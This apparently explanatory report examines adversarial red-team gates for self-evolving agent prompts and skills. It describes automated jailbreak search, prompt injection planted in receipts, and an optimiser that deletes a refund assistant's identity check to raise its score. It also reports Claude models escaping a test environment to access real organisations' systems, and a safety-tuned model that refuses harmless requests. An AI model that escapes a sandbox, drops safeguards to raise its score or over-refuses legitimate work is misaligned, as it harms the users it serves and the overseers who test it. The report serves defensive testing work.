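# Adversarial testing as a gate before automatically evolved prompts and agent skills go into production

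## How prompts and skills change automatically, and what promotion means

Adversarial testing of an AI system is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system misbehave. With an adversarial gate, a new version goes into production only if it passes this testing. Whether to require such a gate has become a pressing question for AI agents, because software now writes many of their instructions, and in some systems a new instruction takes effect before any person has read it.

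### Text that steers an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions that let it act outside the conversation, such as by searching the web, querying a database or making a payment. The model first reads the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on what the agent is for and how it should behave. It then reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until the task is finished.

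A skill is a saved procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a format shared by several agent products, in which each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md with a short description and the full instructions. The folder may also contain scripts or reference documents. The agent reads only the descriptions at startup and opens a full skill when it needs one, so its collection of skills, or skill library, can grow large without adding much text to read at startup. The library also persists between tasks, so a procedure saved during one job can affect a later, unrelated one.

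Editing this text changes what the agent does, because a model's output depends on both its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and the words it is given. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *GEPA* by using software to add irrelevant facts about honey, rivers and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for a maths task. The original instructions, including the answer format, were left intact. GPT-5 Mini's score on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition fell from 76% to 10%, although the model itself had not changed. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

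### Prompt optimisation

The manual way to improve a prompt is to watch the agent fail, add a rule and hope that it sticks, as jedi.be's *Self-Tuning Context*, a practitioner's essay, puts it. An optimiser automates that routine. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is a well-documented one. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a way of scoring the results and a budget of runs, and the software then repeats a cycle:

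1. It picks a version of the prompt from its pool and runs the agent with it on a small batch of tasks.
2. It records the trace (the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs) together with the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler error.
3. A language model reads all of this, attributes the failures to particular instructions and writes a revised prompt. This is the candidate.
4. The agent runs the same batch again with the candidate. If the average score rises, the candidate joins the pool and the software scores it on a separate validation set.

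A search that refines only the best version so far tends to get stuck, so GEPA keeps versions that lead on at least one task, drops those that another version beats on every task, and picks its next starting point from the rest. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest average score on the validation set.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues raised the average score over six benchmarks from 53.03 to 65.22. On HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several documents, the score rose from 38 to 69. One of their starting prompts was a single line, and it grew into a long brief with observations, examples and a search strategy. With a smaller model, their method used about 4,000 runs per task on average, compared with 24,000 for a reinforcement-learning method that alters the model's weights. A developer can therefore rewrite prompts often.

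What the loop optimises fits on one line. It looks for the prompts Π that maximise

E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ]

where Φ is the agent, x a task, m the material for marking it (a correct answer, say) and μ a score between 0 and 1. Anything the developer cares about has to enter through μ. This can work in safety's favour: on PUPA, a benchmark for delegating tasks while preserving privacy, the score rose from 78.57 to 94.47. But a requirement that the score leaves out has no weight in the search at all, however plainly the original prompt stated it.

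### Skill evolution

Prompt optimisation is usually a project with a start and an end, but skill evolution can continue while the agent works. After a task or a turn of conversation, the agent distils a procedure from what happened, stores it, and retrieves it when something similar comes up.

*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns skills from users' habits. After each turn, a language model looks through the user's recent messages for lasting requirements and ignores one-off requests. If it finds any, it writes a candidate skill with a name, a description, instructions, trigger phrases and examples. The software then fetches the most similar skill in the library. A second model, the judge, compares the two and either adds the candidate, merges it into the existing skill or discards it. A merge produces a new version under the old name. When the next request arrives, the software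 ranks the stored skills by relevance and pastes the best matches into the model's prompt, along with an instruction never to mention the retrieval.

This procedure produced 1,858 skills from about 22,500 long conversations between real users and ChatGPT. One skill, for rewriting text in a professional tone, had gone through 34 revisions.

EvoSkill learns from failure instead. An executor agent attempts a batch of questions. A proposer agent reads the traces of the low-scoring attempts alongside the correct answers, then recommends a new skill or an edit to an old one. A builder agent writes the files. The loop scores the result on a validation set and keeps it if it beats the weakest version already held. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, a library merged from several such runs raised Claude Code's accuracy from 60.6% to 67.9%. The validation set there had 17 questions,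 so one question could move a candidate's score by almost six points. But Alzubi and colleagues measured the final accuracy on questions that never entered the loop, which is better evidence that the skills help.

Hermes, Nous Research's agent for everyday use, also writes its own skills. According to the developer's *Skills System*, Hermes saves a procedure after it works out a multi-step task worth repeating, after it finds a way around errors, or after the user corrects it. A background review after a turn can also create or revise skills. So many skills accumulate that Nous Research added a maintenance process to archive the surplus.

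### Usefulness and authorisation

All these systems propose changes and choose among them. Promotion is a further step that puts a candidate into production, where it steers the agent's behaviour for real users. Reuse happens each time the agent acts on the promoted text. These steps are easy to confuse because several systems perform them within seconds of each other.

| System | Proposal | Selection | Promotion | Reuse |
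|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A model rewrites a prompt after reading traces | Higher task score | The developer installs the winner | Every run |
| AutoSkill | A model extracts a skill from user messages | A judge adds, merges or discards | Immediate | When a request matches |
| EvoSkill | A proposer and a builder respond to failures | Higher validation score | The developer installs the winner | When a task calls for the skill |
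| Hermes | The agent or a background review writes a skill | The agent's own assessment | Immediate, unless the user turns approval on | When a task calls for the skill |

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) include this distinction in the formal model in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers. Each candidate update has an estimate of its usefulness under the current evaluator and a separate authorisation condition, which is the safety evidence the system requires before it commits the update. A high usefulness estimate does not help satisfy the authorisation condition, or in their words, "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". They worry that a selection rule that omits a constraint will, over many rounds, retain updates that break it, though they don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

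The survey also separates permission to store something from authority to act on it. An agent may keep a customer's email on file without treating a sentence in it as an instruction. A saved skill has that authority by design, because it exists to be followed. Promotion is therefore the natural place for a check, but Chen and colleagues caution that passing shows compliance only with the controls written into the condition, which may be missing some. The same limit applies to any gate.

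### One round with a refund assistant

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that handles refunds. The prompt now in production, the incumbent, tells the assistant to confirm the customer's identity before it calls the payment tool. The optimiser scores prompts on 50 recorded conversations, and with the incumbent the assistant completes 39 of them (78%). In several of the failed conversations, the customer could not find an order number and gave up. A model reads the traces, attributes these failures to the identity step, and proposes a shorter prompt without it. With this candidate, the assistant completes 42 of the 50 (84%), so the optimiser keeps it.

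Nothing malfunctioned; all 50 recorded customers were who they claimed to be, so the identity check could reduce the number of tasks the assistant completed but not increase it. Suppose the test also included k conversations with impostors and counted a refusal as a success. If the incumbent refused every impostor and the candidate paid them all, the incumbent would score (39 + k)/(50 + k) and the candidate 42/(50 + k). They would tie with three impostors, and the incumbent would lead with four or more.

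Four extra test cases would have saved the line, which is a strong argument for a better regression suite, the fixed set of cases that developers run on every new version. But a regression suite protects only against failures that somebody thought to write down, and attackers can use methods other than impersonation. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model break its rules. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an attached receipt, which the agent then follows as though it came from someone with authority. An adversarial gate would use software to search for such inputs before the candidate went live, though the new refund prompt is weak enough that a stranger could exploit it with an ordinary request.

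*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests how often real loops lose safety in this way, using released systems, including EvoSkill.

### What present pipelines check

GEPA and EvoSkill select on the task score, so the refund candidate would pass. AutoSkill's judge assesses whether a skill is reusable and whether it duplicates an existing one. Its merging step comes closer to addressing the problem, because the model that combines two skills is instructed to keep important checks from the older version. But Yang and colleagues describe no test that the checks survive, and the rewriting skill went through its 34 revisions with only that instruction to protect them.

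Hermes, from Nous Research, offers more controls, but by default the agent can write skills freely. Users can turn on an approval setting that holds each change until a person accepts it. An automatic linter comments on the form of a new skill, for instance when the file is too long, but never blocks it. A separate setting scans agent-written skills for dangerous patterns. For skills installed from public registries, the scan is mandatory, and anything it rates dangerous is blocked. Scanning is useful for a stranger's file, which may contain a command to send out passwords, but it would not catch the fault in the refund prompt, which is a missing line.

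Nous Research has a separate self-evolution project for Hermes, and its published guardrails are the closest thing here to a proper promotion procedure. They include a test suite, size limits, a requirement that the new text preserve the meaning of the old, and human review, but none of these is an adversarial test.

The refund candidate passes the test suite if no test includes an impostor, and it passes the size limit because it is shorter than the incumbent. A strict comparison of meaning would flag the missing duty, but a looser one would pass the candidate because both prompts describe an assistant that handles refunds. The remaining check is the human reviewer, who sees a deleted line next to a gain of six points.

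A good reviewer might ask why the line existed. That is harder to answer when a machine wrote the instructions. The jedi.be essay includes an objection its author got by asking Claude for criticism: after 50 rounds of rewriting, a skill file can turn into a pile of rules with no record of the reasons behind them. A reviewer who can't work out what a rule was for has little to weigh against the higher score.

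## How an adversarial gate works

An adversarial gate would give the reviewer of the refund prompt a record of what the assistant does when somebody tries to exploit it, which the reviewer could weigh against the six-point gain.

### Text, behaviour and pipeline

A gate can inspect the candidate's text, which takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to run. A scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and a line-by-line comparison with the version in production shows what was removed. But the text is a poor guide to how a model will act on it. For example, the irrelevant facts that sharply lowered GPT-5 Mini's maths score would pass any security scanner. Scanners also flag harmless skills, such as one for clearing out old backups, which has to mention deletion.

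To test behaviour, the developer runs the agent with the candidate installed, alongside the tools, system prompt and other skills that it will have in production. This can catch the missing identity check even if nobody noticed the deletion. It can also catch conflicts between a new skill and an old one that may each look fine alone. *Red teaming*, part of the documentation for the agent-building and testing toolkit Strands Agents, advises developers to attack the real agent rather than the bare model, because some failures, such as sending data to an outsider, appear only when the tools are present. A behavioural test misses failures that depend on anything the test environment leaves out.

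The third possible target is the pipeline that writes the candidates. The tester feeds it planted conversations, doctored tool results or misleading feedback and checks whether it produces an unsafe candidate. With AutoSkill, which learns from its users, a tester could play a user who keeps insisting on an unsafe shortcut and see whether the shortcut ends up in the library. Such a test is relevant to every future candidate, but it doesn't show that any particular one is safe. A pipeline can produce an unsafe candidate without being attacked, as happened with the refund prompt, which came from honest customers.

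Each promotion decision concerns one candidate, which affects users through the agent's behaviour. The gate's main check is therefore a behavioural test of that candidate, supplemented by text scans and pipeline tests.

### The search loop

Automated search of this kind began with research on jailbreaking chatbots. In 2023 Chao and colleagues published Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues extended the search in Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores several lines of revision and drops the weak ones to widen coverage while limiting the number of queries. Neither method needs access to the target's weights (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026), so a developer can use them on a system built on someone else's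 model.

Against a chatbot, the attacker wants a harmful reply. Against an agent, it usually wants a harmful action, and the search needs more equipment:

- a list of forbidden outcomes, such as paying a refund over the limit or showing one customer another's records;
- an attacker model that writes the inputs;
- the target agent, with the candidate installed, in a sandbox (an isolated copy of its working environment, with test accounts and imitation tools);
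- a judge, which may be a language model, an ordinary program or both, to determine whether a forbidden outcome occurred;
- a budget of attempts, tokens or time;
- a stopping rule.

Each scenario pairs a task with a forbidden outcome and fixes where the attacker may write. In a direct attack, that is the conversation, with the attacker as the user. An indirect attack uses prompt injection, and the user's own request stays innocent. The search then runs as follows:

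1. Reset the sandbox and start the agent.
2. The attacker model writes an input, using what it knows of the scenario and the record of earlier attempts.
3. The agent works until it finishes or hits a limit.
4. The judge examines the trace and the final state of the sandbox.
5. If the forbidden outcome occurred, save the attack and close the scenario. Otherwise add the attempt to the record and go back to step 1, until the budget runs out.

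Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, write the loop out mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, attempt k is

q_k = M(x, D_{k−1}),  τ_k = A(q_k),  y_k = J(τ_k)

where M is the attacker, x what it knows about the scenario, D_{k−1} the feedback from earlier attempts, A the target agent, τ_k the resulting trace and J the judge, which returns 1 for a forbidden outcome and 0 otherwise. The term D_{k−1} is what makes this a search. Without it, the attacker would be running through a fixed list.

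The developer has to make several choices that affect how hard the test is, including what x contains and how long the conversation runs. Mao and colleagues let the attacker see the task and the public tool interface but hide the agent's private instructions. A developer running a gate could also show the attacker exactly which lines the candidate changed, since new weaknesses are likely to be there. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example, a refund assistant that refuses an impostor's opening request might still comply at the sixth message.

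The sandbox has to be sealed, because the search is designed to make the agent do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Those evaluations tested hacking ability, and a refund assistant is less dangerous. But if someone leaves a live payment key in its sandbox, a successful attack will send real money.

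### Three current systems

Dreadnode, a security company, has built an agent that takes a plain-language description of what to test, picks attack methods, runs them, scores the results and writes the report. Dheekonda and colleagues gave it 68 harmful goals to test against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials in total, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. They say this work usually takes weeks because people assemble the attacks and scorers by hand.

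They acknowledge that the run used only three attack methods, that a full assessment takes days, and that they did not compare the agent's choice of methods with an expert's. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier systems. The target was also a bare model producing text, with no tools to misuse. For someone building a gate, the speed is the useful result. The success rate is less useful because the target was easy to attack. Four-fifths of the attacks that left the request undisguised got through.

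Mao and colleagues address what to keep from one round of testing to the next, a problem that matters more for a gate. If a saved attack worked on the incumbent but fails on the candidate, the weakness may be gone, or it may remain but no longer be triggered by the saved wording. Their system therefore stores each attack along with why it works, what condition it depends on and what observation would prove that explanation wrong. In their example, a series of routine edits to a configuration file removes a security scan from a software project, though each edit is harmless alone. The system saves the lesson that the agent checks edits one at a time, which a tester can apply to a different project.

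The system commits to an explanation before it writes the attack, so it can't invent one after a lucky success. It keeps the explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of them from an attack that worked, and only if the smoothed share of confirmations, (confirmations + 1)/(conclusive tests + 2), is at least 0.6. An explanation with three confirmations therefore survives one refutation (4/6) but not two (4/7). Across two agents (Claude Code and Codex), three underlying models and three sets of scenarios, the process yielded 117 explanations. In tests on unseen scenarios, with one attack per scenario, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

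Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to write a patch for each family of weaknesses, such as an authorisation check before a privileged action. With the patches, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points. It was still above 33% on both agents, so a developer can't assume that a patched candidate will pass.

On the published evidence, Anthropic's Anvil is the most powerful of the three systems. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account of the announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Researchers can supply some opening strategies, and each session then adapts to the target's replies. Anvil attacks Anthropic's own models and the classifiers, separate programs that guard the models by blocking dangerous exchanges.

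Anthropic first had human testers work on eight questions about biological weapons safeguards. In more than seven weeks and 430 hours, they found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three. Anvil then tried the same questions against three generations of classifier. It found a more severe jailbreak than the humans had in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched them in the other. It also succeeded at 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system on a similar budget. These are a company's measurements of its own product, but one result favours the humans. When the researchers sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, 18 appeared only among the humans' attacks and 6 only among Anvil's. A gate that relied entirely on automated search would have missed those 18 strategies in that sample.

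Anthropic has also made Anvil fast enough to run often by building a bank of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of a safeguard in the same order. A developer who puts a new skill into production every afternoon would need a similarly fast evaluation.

Attacker models may refuse to attack. When the model that drives Anvil ran with its usual safeguards on, they blocked 97% of sessions in one set of tests, most of them at the first request. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model directing Dreadnode's agent sometimes refuses too, which is why his team used a Kimi model from Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. In a gate, refusals can cause a false pass, because a candidate that was never attacked has a clean log and looks robust. The developer should count the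 attacker's refusals separately and treat the scenarios it refused as untested.

### Attack success rates

"Attack success rate" can mean at least two things. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate per scenario after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds:

ASR@k = (1/N) Σ max(y_i1, …, y_ik)

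where N is the number of scenarios, the sum runs over them and y_ij is 1 if attempt j in scenario i succeeds. An attacker who can try again cares about the rate per scenario, which can only rise as k grows.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, ASR@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 64% for p = 2% and 50 attempts. In practice, p varies between scenarios, so the success rate per attempt is not enough to calculate ASR@k. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of single attempts. The first has an independent 10% chance of failing on any attempt in any scenario, while the second always fails in a tenth of the scenarios and never fails in the rest. After ten attempts per scenario, the first will have failed at least once in about 65% of scenarios and the second in 10%.

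The formula also fails for an adaptive search, because the search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. A search that stops at its first success makes fewer attempts in the easy scenarios, which lowers the success rate per attempt.

The Dreadnode test's success rate is 85%, 59.5% or about 5%, depending on how the rate is defined. The headline rate is 85%, which is 573 findings from 674 attacks. But Dheekonda and colleagues also report that 401 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in a refusal. Full and partial successes add up to 421. The remaining 152 findings match the number that the software graded as low severity, so the headline figure appears to count some refusals as successes. Dividing the full jailbreaks by all 7,727 trials gives about 5%.

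Anvil could send thousands of messages for one task, whereas Mao and colleagues allowed a single attack per scenario with no feedback. Their targets also differed. Anvil's rate of 95% (118 of 124 tasks), compared with 47.0% for Mao and colleagues, therefore doesn't show that Anvil is twice as good an attacker.

Anthropic also measures how many requests an attacker needs before half the sessions succeed, which avoids choosing k. In tests of whether an attacker could extract a model's hidden reasoning, the number for Opus 5.5 was 2,631 with an early version of the safeguard and 9,003 with the current one, according to 智东西. The safeguard still fails, but the attacker needs more than three times as many requests. For a gate, the simplest solution is to fix k in advance and give every version the same budget.

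### The refund assistant at the gate

Suppose the shop's developers write 200 scenarios. In some, an impostor asks for a refund. In others, a receipt contains a planted instruction, or a genuine customer tries to get more than the limit allows. The developers run the search against the incumbent and the candidate separately, with 20 attempts per scenario, and check every apparent success by hand. The incumbent fails 4 scenarios and the candidate fails 14, including 3 that the incumbent also fails.

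| | Candidate withstands | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent withstands | 185 | 11 |
| Incumbent fails | 1 | 3 |

The two prompts had the same result in 188 scenarios, so only the other 12 help show which is safer. The candidate did worse in 11 of them. If the prompts were equally safe, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Under a one-sided sign test, the chance of the candidate doing worse in at least 11 of the 12 would then be (12 + 1)/4,096, or about 0.003. This figure assumes a single submission; an optimiser that keeps resubmitting has more chances to pass by luck. The gate blocks any candidate with a p-value below 0.05, so it blocks this one. The developers can then read the 11 conversations, find the missing identity check and add the attacks to their regression suite.

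The gate should search for attacks against the candidate directly, not just replay those that worked on the incumbent. Mao and colleagues found that attacks developed against one model kept 88% of their strength on another on average, but some transferred much less well. Attacks learned on MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded in 43% of scenarios against Kimi-K2.6, while attacks developed on Kimi itself succeeded in 71%. A new prompt is usually a smaller change than a new model, but testing a candidate only with attacks developed against something else still makes it look safer than it is.

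The developers could instead use an absolute threshold and block any candidate that fails more than a set share of scenarios. The incumbent's failure rate is 2% and the candidate's is 7%. With a limit of 5%, the gate blocks the candidate, as before. With a limit of 10%, the candidate goes live, although it fails 11 scenarios that the incumbent passes and gains only three completed conversations in the optimiser's test. With a limit of 1%, both exceed the limit, and the shop has to decide whether to switch off an assistant that is already serving customers. A threshold is easy to explain, but the right number depends on how difficult the scenarios are, and a developer can lower the failure rate by adding easy ones.

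Comparison with the incumbent mostly avoids that, because the test ignores easy scenarios that both versions withstand. However, it allows slow decline. Suppose each candidate fails three more scenarios than the version before it and fixes none. The sign test gives a p-value of 1/8, or 0.125, so the candidate passes the gate. After ten such promotions, the assistant fails 34 scenarios out of 200 instead of 4. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would catch this.

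Comparing candidates with the incumbent also gives little protection when the incumbent is bad. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an AI agent to restore the safety of a version of Google's Gemma model that had lost its refusals. The experiment changed the model's weights rather than a prompt, but it used this kind of gate. A candidate was rejected, whatever its overall score, if it gave more harmful help than the starting model or if its refusals of harmless requests rose by more than five points. The starting model gave harmful help in 470 of 663 judgments, so a candidate could have met the first condition while still giving harmful help 70% of the time.

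The second condition turned out to be the useful one. On questions held back until the end, the chosen candidate gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments, but it refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 (7.2%), up from none, and so failed a check it had passed during development. A refund assistant that refuses everybody would similarly withstand all 200 attacks. The gate should therefore combine a comparison with the incumbent, an absolute ceiling and a limit on lost usefulness. The developers may also want to add outcomes that block promotion after a single confirmed case.

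### When the judge is wrong

In the refund example, the developers checked every success by hand. With thousands of attempts, they would rely on the judge, and judges make mistakes. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that a language model used as a scorer has the same biases and failure modes as the models it scores.

Let r be the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. The rate that the developers observe is

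q = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe runs. That makes 288 flags, an observed failure rate of 2.88%. About 69% of the flags are false, despite the low false-alarm rate, because safe runs far outnumber failures, and that share grows as the agent gets safer.

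If s and f are known, r = (q − f)/(s − f). But the result is sensitive to f. If the developers believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would estimate a true failure rate of 0.43%, less than half the real one. To measure f that precisely, people have to label a large sample of runs.

Search makes false alarms more damaging because it gives the judge many chances to err. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 20 attempts is about 33%, so about a third of safe scenarios would count as failures. An attacker model that learns from the judge's verdicts makes this worse, because it will drift towards inputs that cause judge errors as readily as towards those that cause agent failures.

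One remedy is to separate the check that stops the search from the final verdict. In Strands Agents, each attack method has a lightweight check for whether to stop, and a separate judge then reads the whole conversation and the record of tool calls. Another remedy is to have several judges review each apparent success. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If three judges with the error rates above voted on every run and erred independently, the false-alarm rate would fall from 2% to about 0.12%, and roughly 11% of flags would be false. However, language models tend to misread the same things, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

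False alarms don't necessarily ruin a comparison between versions, because they affect both. Suppose one final verdict per scenario adds four false failures to each side of the refund test, all in scenarios that both versions withstood. The split of 11 to 1 becomes 15 to 5, and the result of the sign test rises from 0.003 to about 0.02. The gate still blocks the candidate, but the false alarms could hide a smaller real difference. An absolute threshold lacks this protection. With a limit of 2%, the agent in the calculation above would fail on its observed rate even though its true rate is within the limit.

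People can also be too generous when they count successful attacks. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an outside team of experts reported breaking through in 11 of the 22 pairings of task and model that they tried. When Anthropic read the records, it found that in 9 of the 11 the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Those 9 were not failures of the system under test, because Anthropic's definition required the protected model to carry out every step.

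The best way to cut false alarms is to check what the agent did instead of what it wrote. In the refund sandbox, a short program can read the payment ledger and check whether money went to an account that the scenario assigns to the impostor. A judge reading only the chat might flag an assistant that promises a refund but never calls the payment tool. It might also miss an assistant that makes the payment and then writes a polite refusal, which is a more dangerous error. Mao and colleagues use judges that consider both the trace and the resulting state of the environment, and one of the benchmarks for Anvil requires the target to read a protected marker, which is hard to do by accident. If such checks reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with everything else as before, about 10% of flags would be false instead of 69%.

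A state check finds only the changes it was written to look for, and some failures don't change any state. If the assistant reveals another customer's address, the ledger stays the same, so a judge still has to read the reply. A tester can also plant a made-up customer record in the sandbox and have a program search every reply for its details, though this catches only details that the assistant repeats word for word.

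## Three views on whether the gate should be compulsory

An adversarial gate takes work to run, and an optimiser can produce a new candidate every day. Developers, security agencies and regulators disagree about when that work is worthwhile. Some want a check before every promotion, while others want the amount of testing to depend on the change. A third group would rather put the effort into limiting what the agent can do, whatever its instructions. Some organisations belong to more than one group.

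### A check before every promotion

The case for a compulsory adversarial gate runs as follows:

1. The optimiser rewards usefulness alone, so a candidate can lose a safeguard without losing points.
2. A promoted instruction affects every later task that loads it, and the agent has it in view when it writes further skills.
3. Removing a bad instruction afterwards repairs little, because whatever the agent built on it remains.
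4. The check therefore has to come before promotion, and it has to cover every candidate, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones are bad.
5. Ordinary tests rarely contain hostile inputs, so the check has to include a search for them.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, make the fullest argument for checking before promotion. They work at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and they describe the growth of a skill library from one round to the next as

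M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r),  S_r ~ π(· | M_{r−1})

where M_r is the library after round r, S_r the batch of new skills, π the process that writes them and G the gate. In most existing systems, G admits everything. The old library appears twice in the formula, once because its skills stay and once because the agent has them in view while it writes the new ones. A flawed skill can therefore pass its reasoning to others that never mention it. A proper clean-up would have to find all of these descendants, and existing libraries don't record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a given one. In the Tencent experiment, deleting the culprits won back only a small part of the lost performance.

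The Tencent gate is compulsory for every skill, but it isn't adversarial. A new skill starts in a tier that the agent can't see. To leave it, the skill s must have the right format and must satisfy

R(M ∪ {s}) ≥ R(M)

where R is the success rate on a set of held-out tasks. It must also get past a language model that looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The software then adds the survivors one at a time and keeps only those that improve the joint success rate. Nobody attacks the agent at any stage. A skill with the same fault as the refund prompt would do well in the comparison, and the reviewing model could easily overlook a missing line.

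The evidence that removal comes too late is also about performance. Shang and colleagues counted how many computing tasks the agent completed, not how often it did something forbidden. A missing identity check might spread to later skills in the same way, but showing this would require separate evidence.

Chen and colleagues would also put the gate before the system saves an item, and have it check whether the item's source has the right to influence later work. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the system runs any tests packaged with a code-backed skill and refuses to register the skill until they pass. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, patches the skill and tries again. Skills packaged without tests skip this check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, recommending that every new skill go through a sandbox and automated tests of safety as well as capability, and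 that a person approve the move to the production library. It does not call for jailbreak-style search as part of the safety tests.

OpenAI's developer guide recommends red teaming, another name for adversarial testing, before deployment. It can expose misuse that tests of whether a system behaves as intended miss, so the guide recommends it as a complement to those tests. According to the guide, mature programmes "often use both", but OpenAI doesn't make this a rule for each new prompt. The company also offers a managed red-teaming service, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

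Amazon's cloud division comes closer to a rule. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* advises customers to run automated security scans "on each deploy and on schedule", and to hold regular human-led exercises with scenarios such as prompt injection and tool misuse. It also advises them to document findings and track them until they're fixed. But it doesn't tell them to block a deployment because of a finding, and it rates the risk of skipping the practice as medium. A scan tied to deployments also wouldn't run when an agent such as Hermes writes itself a new skill in the middle of a conversation, because nobody deploys anything.

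Between them, these organisations support every premise in the list, but none asks for a jailbreak-style search that can block any promotion to production.

### Testing in proportion to the change

The argument for proportionate testing starts from what a typical edit looks like:

1. Most edits adjust wording, order or examples and leave the agent's tools, data and permissions as they were.
2. The damage that an agent can do depends mainly on those tools, data and permissions.
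3. For ordinary edits, a regression suite catches the return of known faults, and a person who reads the edit alongside the results can catch many new ones.
4. Controls that slow down legitimate work encourage people to avoid them.
5. Adversarial search should therefore wait for edits that touch permissions, tools or safety rules.

Google's workflow for improving agents is close to this in practice. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes how a coding agent gathers or simulates test conversations, runs the agent under test, sends the results to a separate service for grading, suggests a fix and compares the new version with the previous baseline. The developer makes the final decision ("It proposes; you approve").

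In their example, a developer worries that a travel planner ignores changes users make mid-conversation. The workflow simulates 25 conversations and adds a measure for this fault. In three of the four failures, the planner had recorded the new details correctly but repeated the old ones in its reply, an error that a reader skimming the transcripts could miss. After a round of fixes, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%.

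The workflow measured that fault because the developer had named it, so, like a regression suite, it can miss faults nobody has named. Melnyk and Dai are writing about quality, though, not arguing against adversarial testing. They also warn that the model-based scores are only a directional signal and that simulated conversations don't replace real traffic.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has the best list of changes that deserve a closer look. OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments that could change its impact. If an update lets a read-only connection write, the new actions should stay blocked until the responsible person has reviewed them. OpenAI also warns that heavy controls can push users towards less governed alternatives. AWS advises scanning at each deployment, but it also wants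 the frequency of assessments to match each agent's risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires human review for skills in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

This position assumes that a regression suite and a human reviewer are enough for all the other edits, but none of these sources argues that outright. The refund prompt is a hard case for this assumption. The new version has the same tools, data and payment limit as the old one, but lacks the sentence requiring an identity check. A rule covering edits to safety instructions would catch the deletion only if someone had marked that sentence as a safety instruction before the optimiser started work. That is easy to do in a short prompt written by a person, but much harder in a long brief written by a machine.

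The size of an edit is a poor guide as well, as the irrelevant facts in GPT-5 Mini's maths instructions showed.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have faced the same problem with products that change after approval. The EU and the United States each have a legal model that lets a developer settle in advance which changes won't need new approval.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must undergo a conformity assessment, which establishes whether they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters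 the system's intended purpose. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the system needs a new assessment even if the current user keeps it and nobody distributes it further.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fairly describes an agent that writes its own skills.

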